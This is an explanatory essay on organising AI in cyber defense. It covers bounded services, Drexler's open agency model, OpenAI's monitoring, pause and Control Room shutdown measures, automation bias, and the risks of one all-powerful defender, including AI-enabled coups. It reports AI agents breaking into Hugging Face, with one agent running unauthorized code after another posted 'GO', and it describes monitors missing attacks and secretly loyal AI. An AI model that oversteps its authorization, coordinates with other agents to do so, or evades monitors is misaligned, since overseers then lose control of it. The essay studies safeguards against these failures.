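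Some services can meet this standard more easily than others. A program that writes patches can work on a copy of the code with no network connection, and one that sorts alerts needs only to read the log and record its decisions. But a program that responds to an intruder has to change real machines, so its owners can't isolate it from the network it defends. They must rely instead on a short list of permitted actions and an expiry time.

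### Narrower models

Another way to keep a component within its task is to use one that can do little else. A patrol scheduler can't send an email, even if its designers specify the payoffs badly. Specialized programs already do a good deal of defensive work, such as fuzzing for software flaws and proving theorems about the seL4 microkernel.

Small general models, like the one that sorted alerts almost as well as GPT-4.1, are a compromise. They can usually do less damage than larger models when they break rules, but they don't necessarily break them less often, since AISI found no clear link between capability and rule-breaking.

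Specialized AI systems have more trouble with unfamiliar problems. In the CAGE contests, for example, the learned defenders did much worse against a new attacker. The two models that solved Zero Energy are general-purpose and drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, according to Help Net Security. An intruder with that range might find a weakness that none of several narrow defenders covers. But Zero Energy tests attackers, so it doesn't establish that a defender needs the same breadth, and an isolating kernel like seL4 doesn't need such knowledge.

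A defender can often benefit from a general model without putting it in charge of anything. The model can study last week's intrusions on an isolated machine and write a new detection rule. People or other programs then test and install the rule, which can only raise alerts. This is Drexler's separation of development from use. This process is too slow against an intruder who changes his plan every few minutes. A defender who needs a general model against such an intruder has to give it access to live machines.

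## Can people and institutions hold the goals while AI does the work?

An owner can give a general model access to live machines without giving it a lasting goal. A hospital's aim of protecting its patients' records year after year exists in its policies, budget and job descriptions, so no AI component needs to have it. One component can forecast which systems intruders will probably attack this month, another can draft several responses, and a third can carry out the one the head of security chooses. Each job ends, and the hospital orders new jobs when it needs them.

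A long and varied defense seems to require an open-ended goal. An institution, rather than a machine, could hold that goal while AI services do the work. This division works only if people make the important decisions in time and with some independence from the AI's advice.

### Tactics for machines, strategy for people

In section 27 of his report, Drexler argues that competition will push people to hand over fast decisions to AI, but not the most important ones. In tactical tasks such as guiding missiles or trading shares, whoever decides more slowly tends to lose. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and vaguer criteria, but they are usually less urgent. An AI system that could make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest excellent options, so people would lose little by making the final choice themselves.

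Drexler would have a machine discard a plan only if another plan was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If a program drafted four responses to an intrusion at a hospital, for example, it would compare them this way instead of giving each a single overall score, because such a score could misrepresent how people weigh one kind of harm against another.

| Plan | Records the intruder will probably copy | Operations canceled |
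|---|---|---|
| A. Watch and gather evidence | 5,000 | 0 |
| B. Disconnect the records system | 500 | 20 |
| C. Disconnect half the wards | 600 | 30 |
| D. Disconnect everything | 0 | 200 |

Plan C is worse than B on both counts, so the program can drop it. To choose among the other three, somebody has to decide how many canceled operations to accept to protect a patient's privacy.

People can also approve fast responses long before anyone needs them. Drexler points out that American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it provides for overwhelming retaliation at short notice. He expects senior officials to keep their authority, because giving up each further decision would bring more risk and less benefit. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at least affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

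Tactical decisions can add up to a strategic one, so the boundary between tactics and strategy is less stable than Drexler's argument suggests. Isolating one laptop at a hospital is a tactical decision, but a program that isolates 5,000 of them one at a time has shut the hospital down. On May 6, 2010, automated trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, though nobody had decided to crash the market. People therefore have to limit the total effect of automatic actions as well as each individual action.

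Drexler also thinks that events requiring a new strategy faster than people can choose one will be rare. That is plausible for accidents, but an intelligent attacker has a reason to cause such events. Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of options and pick one by instinct, or that the strategy could allow great flexibility in an emergency. But greater flexibility leaves more of the strategic decision to the machine.

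### Proposing, judging and acting

In Drexler's *The open agency model* (2023), people give a goal and a budget to models that generate many different plans. Other models criticize the plans, and people use the criticism to choose and revise plans, discarding most of them. Agents then carry out the chosen plan in bounded tasks, each with a schedule, a budget and someone to report to.

This arrangement has two advantages over a single agent that plans and acts. First, the plan has to be in a form that another component can carry out, so people are more likely to be able to read it too, and they can reject a plan that is poorly explained. Second, the goal is easier to change, because people can put a different one in the planning model's next prompt, whereas an agent may resist the change.

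The model describes roles, and Drexler says a single very capable system could fill all of them. That would be convenient, but the critics might then make the same mistakes as the planner.

Drexler recommends this structure for long projects that combine many skills, such as building a factory. He thinks a single agent can be efficient and harmless for tasks like driving a car or playing a board game. Defense includes both kinds of work. Planning next year's security is much like building a factory, while fighting an intruder who changes methods every few minutes is more like driving.

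A reader's comment on the essay questions how much control people have when they choose among plans. Choosing one of *N* plans conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what they want, which is three bits for eight plans and only about 32 for four billion. A detailed plan contains thousands of bytes, so nearly all of its content comes from the machine. The commenter would rather have people compare drafts repeatedly and give feedback. This is good advice, but the calculation leaves out the goal and the limits that people wrote at the start. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a decision matters, since a refusal can stop a plan but conveys only one bit.

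### Thirty minutes to find a false alarm

OpenAI adopted a procedure of this kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and describes it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

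Staff who are unsure therefore have to stop the model, whereas on June 27 the staff on call let the test continue after an alert. But a person still has to pause the model, so it keeps running if nobody answers the page. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff did not respond within a short period. Its summary of the incident gives the eventual aim as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The table shows what that would change.

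| Decision | Under the 30-minute rule | With fully autonomous shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Which boundaries are critical | The company, beforehand | The company, beforehand |
| Whether an activity seems to cross one | Monitoring models | Monitoring models |
| Whether to stop it | Staff, who must pause it unless they clear it | Monitoring models |
| Whether the alarm was false | Staff, before any pause | Staff, after the stop |
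| Whether to restart | People with authority to approve it | Presumably the same people |

OpenAI had built part of this by November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room fails, the model can't produce output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a monitoring system can send the order to stop. Researchers must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe, before they run a model as an agent. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

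OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something. If staff then take 30 minutes and Control Room takes 35 seconds, the whole response could take just over an hour. People have come close to that in practice. According to OpenAI, AISI contained one of its July incidents within about an hour of detecting it. The agents at Hugging Face needed most of 13 hours to spread from one machine to several groups of machines, so a response within an hour would have been soon enough to limit the damage. Removing the staff's half hour would roughly halve the response time.

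Automatic shutdown suits this job because a mistaken stop loses only some research time, and staff can restart the work. Stopping a defensive agent during an attack is more dangerous. If a false alarm halts the program containing an intruder, the intruder can continue, and he may have set off the alarm himself. A hospital that adopted OpenAI's rule would also need a fallback, such as keeping the affected machines isolated until people took over.

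Shutdown also depends on the monitor detecting a problem. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it has the benefit of hindsight. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in every run.

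### People who accept wrong advice

Staff who check a machine's advice often accept it even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These students responded to only 59 percent of the problems the aid failed to mention, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time, although accurate gauges contradicted the aid.

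Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss too many. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the advice was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

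Adding a second person does not reliably prevent these errors either. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that pairs made them as often as people working alone. Warning people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, and holding them accountable for accuracy reduced both kinds of error. Institutions can take both measures. But the volunteers in the flight experiments were not professionals defending a real network, so the exact error rates may not apply to that work.

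Under OpenAI's rule, accepting a mistaken alert does little harm because it leads to a pause. The greater danger is that staff learn to dismiss alerts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of the drug-safety warnings on their computers. Many warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often sensible. But an engineer who has found 19 false alarms in a row may not check the next alert carefully.

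Approval can become routine in the same way. Patriot crews have approved fatal launches because they trusted the system. But we can't tell from the approval rate alone whether this has happened. The US court that authorizes foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of about 33,900 applications from 1979 to 2012, but its chief judge reported that it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications during three months of 2013. Officials may also withhold weak requests because they expect the court to reject them.

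A better test is to submit some bad proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test screeners this way by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays they see. A security center could do the same with harmful response plans, as long as a separate program prevented anyone from carrying them out.

### Choosing a response before knowing who attacked

In RAND's 2025 exercise, participants played senior officials facing a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Their responses suggest how hard it can be to choose a strategy in a crisis. Smith and colleagues report that participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought the country's current capabilities would not be enough. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought it might have spread too widely for any effective response.

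Approving prompt responses in advance is difficult because the right response may depend on who is responsible for an attack, which nobody may know yet. Officials can authorize some measures beforehand because they make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating damaged power stations and restoring backups. Retaliation, however, requires knowing who attacked. If analysts are 70 percent sure that China is responsible, striking back has a 30 percent chance of hitting a country that did nothing. Sharing evidence with Beijing might be essential against a rogue AI but unwise if China had launched the attack.

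Attribution can also take much longer than the attack. Nine days passed between the start of the Hugging Face break-in and the discovery that the agents were OpenAI's, even though both companies wanted to know. AI services can search the evidence faster, but an attacker can plant false clues in it, and tired officials may accept the first name a program gives them.

The participants in the exercise wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis. Drexler's scheme would supply all of these. The exercise can't show that officials would use them well, but the participants disagreed about whom to blame and what to do, and faster machines alone would not settle those disagreements.

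### Is the institution an agent?

Critics can object that this proposal only moves agency from the AI to the institution. Judged by the four properties, a national security service looks like an agent, as did the organization in Drexler's defensive scheme. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating something as an agent if assuming it has beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) gives countries as an example. A security service that uses AI components also meets this test.

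According to another comment on *The open agency model*, the whole system could drift toward a goal nobody wanted even if every component behaved well, as corporations made up of good people sometimes do. The commenter adds that corporations and totalitarian regimes can be very hard to redirect. Drexler is right that the next prompt can give a planning model a new goal, but the institution writing the prompts may not change its own goal so easily.

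The objection is correct, and a defense organized this way does contain an agent at the highest level. But people have centuries of practice in restraining institutions and no comparable practice in restraining a superintelligent machine. Legislatures can cut a security service's budget, courts can forbid an operation, and prosecutors can charge the people who carry it out. The FBI, for example, needed nine warrants to remove PlugX from computers in the United States.

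Dividing work among offices also makes abuse harder, because the people who choose a target may need others to fund the operation and still others to audit it. But information gets lost between offices, as OpenAI's early sighting of the message board did. Slow procedures give people time to object to a bad decision, but they also give an attacker time to finish. This is a good reason to approve fast responses in advance where people can easily undo them, and to keep slow procedures for the rest.

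Institutions also contain people who can refuse. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov used general knowledge about war that was not part of the warning system.

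### What disappears with the staff

If AI components gradually replace the people in an institution, it loses some of its power to refuse orders, even if its laws and offices stay the same. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

If an illegal order has to pass through 20 people, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. If AI components that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance falls to 19 percent. Real people influence one another, so 88 percent is probably too high, but the drop would still be large.

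Developers could also train the components to refuse illegal orders. According to OpenAI, some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did refuse. They read the message board, judged the hacking unethical and left, but this did not prevent the break-in. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorization. A component's refusal can protect people only if it reaches a person who can stop the work and other components cannot forge that person's approval. Twenty copies of one model might also all accept the same clever justification, so they would be a poor substitute for 20 people.

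The people who remain may become worse at judging the machines' work. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before they began using AI. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the decline. If the same thing happens to security analysts, they will still have the right to overrule their tools but will be worse at knowing when they should. A security center can slow this by having analysts investigate some alerts unaided, but it will then need more analysts to handle the same number of alerts.

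## What is risked by giving one defensive system broad authority?

A security center that can't find enough skilled analysts has a reason to hand its whole defense to one AI system. The system would read every log and payment record and monitor every camera, and it could lock accounts, stop machines and send guards without anyone's approval. A government might want the same thing for an entire country.

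### The case for a single defender

A single defensive system has no boundaries between services for an attacker to exploit. Ten separate services form 45 pairs, and in any pair one service may fail to pass on information the other needs.

A single defender can also combine clues that mean little separately. Suppose one hospital in 10,000 is under serious attack on a given day. An odd email, an unusual badge order and a late visit to the server room are each 20 times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day. A service that sees one of these clues should put the chance of an attack at about 0.2 percent, so it would reasonably ignore the clue. If the clues are otherwise independent, a defender that sees all three should put the chance at 44 percent.

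Finally, separate services can interfere with each other. One may disconnect a server while another is using it to restore backups, whereas a single defender could do both in the right order.

A coordinator can combine clues and report what it finds without having the power to act. Spies would still want to break into any program that could read everything. The need for a fast, coordinated response is a better reason for broad authority than the need to combine clues, at least where nobody could have prepared a joint plan beforehand.

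### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from every home, and many cities would have been destroyed. He hypothesizes that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

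Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, at least eight would still succeed.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what each wearer is doing and sends suspicious cases to officers, who can question the wearer or call the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP. False alarms would be a serious problem. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, the system could then wrongly condemn at most 800,000 people, or one person in 10,000.

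A forum post, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their rarity matters a great deal if each attacker can destroy only one city, but much less if a single attacker can kill billions.

Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to be unusual, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says other considerations may outweigh the reason he gives for these powers. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

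A surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning. A government could therefore build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom acknowledges that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

Bostrom's argument supports complete coverage and very reliable enforcement, but it doesn't show that a single AI agent should provide them. Several organizations might be able to do so together. In his illustration, AI only classifies behavior, officers decide what to do, and both people and software watch the officers.

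### One faulty file

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled millions of computers it was protecting. Part of its Falcon software runs in the Windows kernel, where it can detect every program launch and block harmful files. It also loads early during startup to catch malware that also loads early. These are sensible choices for a defender, but a program that fails in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

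CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash. In February 2024, the company added a method for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The method's definition listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the test files and the first files sent to customers accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read it.

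The July 19 file required a particular 21st value. A checking program approved the file because it was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing at startup, and somebody had to repair them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to come back online.

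Falcon hardly pursues a goal, and sending it a file is a short job with a definite end. The outage happened because Falcon could crash every machine it ran on and CrowdStrike released the same file to customers without trying it on a small group first. A defense made of bounded services can therefore fail in the same way. No attacker was involved, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says an attacker could not have exploited the bug.

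CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of fields, hired two outside companies to review its code, and given customers more control over when they receive such files. It also releases them in stages. If the faulty file had gone to 1 percent of the machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Releasing updates in stages delays protection for most customers. Suppose one update in 10,000 is as bad as this one, and the company waits four hours after trying each update on 1 percent of machines. The wait prevents about 840 crashes per update on average. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, the wait is worthwhile as long as it lets attackers into fewer than 840 additional machines per update. A break-in often does more harm, so the company might shorten the wait when an attack is spreading quickly.

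### Trusted software in the wrong hands

A trial on a few machines would probably not have exposed the back door in SolarWinds' Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence planted malware on the computers that built Orion. During a build, the malware briefly replaced one source file with a version that contained the back door, so programmers who read the stored code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished program and sent it out as a normal update.

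About 18,000 customers installed the infected updates. The back door did nothing for up to two weeks, so the first customers to receive it would have had little reason to complain. The hackers then chose their victims, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Nobody exposed the operation until December, roughly nine months after the first infected updates.

Customers had let Orion connect to machines throughout their networks, often with powerful credentials. This access made it useful to them and valuable to the hackers. An AI defender with authority over a whole country would be a far more valuable target. An intruder who controlled it could use its powers and make it ignore him.

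### Many copies of one defender

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned about widely shared software when Windows had about 94 percent of the American consumer market. They compared this monoculture to a farm that grows a single crop. Spare computers protect against random faults, such as a broken disk, but not against an attack that works on all of them. The Slammer worm spread quickly because so many computers had the same flaw. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft published the report, but the report's reasoning applies to any dominant product.

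Geer and colleagues proposed using several kinds of system as a remedy. Suppose nine million machines run one security product, with a 1 percent chance each year of a flaw that disables them all. If three independent products with the same risk protect three million machines each, the average loss stays at 90,000 machines a year. The chance of losing all nine million falls from one in 100 to one in a million, but the chance of losing at least three million rises to about 3 percent. This is usually a good trade, because people can use the surviving machines while they repair the others.

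Diversity can make a single network less secure, however. If breaking any one of the three products gives an attacker access to everything, he has three chances instead of one. Products can also be less diverse than they look, as when AI defenders from different companies all run the same model.

Microsoft later added some diversity within Windows. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports Microsoft's announcement that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist viruses and worms. An attack that depends on finding the same code in the same place would then fail on many machines. Scrambling would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because every copy of Falcon would still have tried to read the missing value.

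### Whoever commands the defender

A defensive system can work as its designers intended and still be dangerous, because it serves whoever commands it. To stop an attack anywhere, it must be able to watch and disable any machine, including journalists' phones, the courts' computers and the army's radios.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help one person or a small group seize control of a country. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey a single leader, who would no longer have to persuade anyone. Their developer might make them secretly loyal to one person while they appeared to serve the state. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

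In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a president hacks into the army's AI systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. The commander of a national defender might not need to hack anything, because the defender would already have permission to enter those systems. The commander might also need few supporters. Davidson and colleagues point out that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and that small forces have succeeded when they could keep others from intervening. Cutting off the army's communications for a day might be enough to do that. The defender's logs would also be the main evidence of any cyberattack, so its commander could invent an attack, blame a foreign country and declare an emergency.

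These are scenarios, and Davidson and colleagues say that the risks depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Mature democracies have rarely had coups. But disabling machines on a large scale doesn't require advanced AI, since CrowdStrike did it by accident. A plotter's main obstacle today would be finding people willing to carry out the rest of his plan, and obedient AI could replace them. Dividing the defense into bounded services would not help if one person could give orders to all of them. Leaving the goals with an institution would not help either if one official controlled it.

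### Models for selected defenders

AI companies already decide who may use some of the strongest hacking models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They do this mainly to give selected defenders time to repair their software before attackers have a similar model.

Davidson and colleagues recommended a similar order a year earlier. They would share such abilities first with people who secure critical systems, especially at AI companies and in the military, and later with others. They also want several parties to monitor the work, because someone who finds a flaw could secretly exploit it instead of fixing it.

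Restricting access leaves other defenders with weaker tools. Hugging Face had a similar problem when safeguards on commercial models hindered its investigation. Restriction also concentrates dangerous knowledge. Anthropic has found flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and their unpublished details would be very useful to a thief or a dishonest employee. The company also keeps its own access to the model and chooses who else may use it.

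The defenders' advantage is temporary. Davidson and colleagues note that less wealthy groups can often reproduce leading abilities a year or two later. A hospital that is slow to install patches could use up most or all of that time. Restricting access is therefore reasonable for a while, but only if defenders use the time to install patches and the company gradually gives more defenders access.

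### What the remedies cost

A remedy that works well against an accident may do nothing about a corrupt official.

| Remedy | Faulty update | Hijacked software | Abuse by the person in charge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged updates | Strong protection | Weak if the back door waits | None | Later protection for most users |
| Several independent defenders | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Help if they answer to different people | Gaps between them, or duplicated work |
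| Divided authority | Little help | Little help if the intruder can bypass approval | Strong protection | Time to get approval |
| Expiry dates | Little help | Limit how long stolen permissions work | Help if renewal isn't automatic | Protection may lapse during an attack |
| Outside audit | May find the fault | May find the back door | May expose secret loyalties or misuse | Time, and more people with access to secrets |

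Dividing authority does not have to cause much delay. Suppose any three of five officials can authorize a defender to disable machines across the country. If each official has an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for one official acting alone. If each can answer within five minutes 90 percent of the time, at least three will answer in time in 99 percent of emergencies, compared with 90 percent for a single official and 59 percent if all five had to answer. These figures would be much worse if the five officials owed their jobs to the same person.

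Bostrom proposes dividing control over surveillance too. His proposal is an early version of the structured transparency that Drexler later advocated. Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Bostrom thinks this may be technically possible but leaves open how likely it is in practice.

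For defensive systems to be independent of each other, they must also be developed independently. Davidson and colleagues warn that buying military AI from several suppliers is not enough if the suppliers all used one company's AI to design their products. Two defensive systems that watch the same machines leave fewer gaps than two that each watch half of them, but they cost more and raise more false alarms.

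A program's permissions can be set to expire, but the cameras and software it uses stay in place. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that an architecture of surveillance would be hard to dismantle once it existed. Officials who wanted to keep using it would only have to renew the permissions.

Auditors need to see more than a system's answers. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team that could only query a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. If one AI project were far ahead of all others, outsiders might lack the skill to audit it. Auditors can also make simpler checks, such as storing a digital fingerprint of a model after training and later confirming that nobody has changed it. Similarly, another organization might have found the SolarWinds back door by building Orion from the same stored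 code and comparing the result with SolarWinds' version.

The number of gaps a defense can tolerate depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. A hospital can usually recover from an intruder who gets through a gap between two defensive systems, so it has little reason to give one system power over everything. When a weapon could destroy a city, a gap might do far more harm than a false alarm. Even then, one system could watch for such weapons while police forces that answered to different courts made the arrests.
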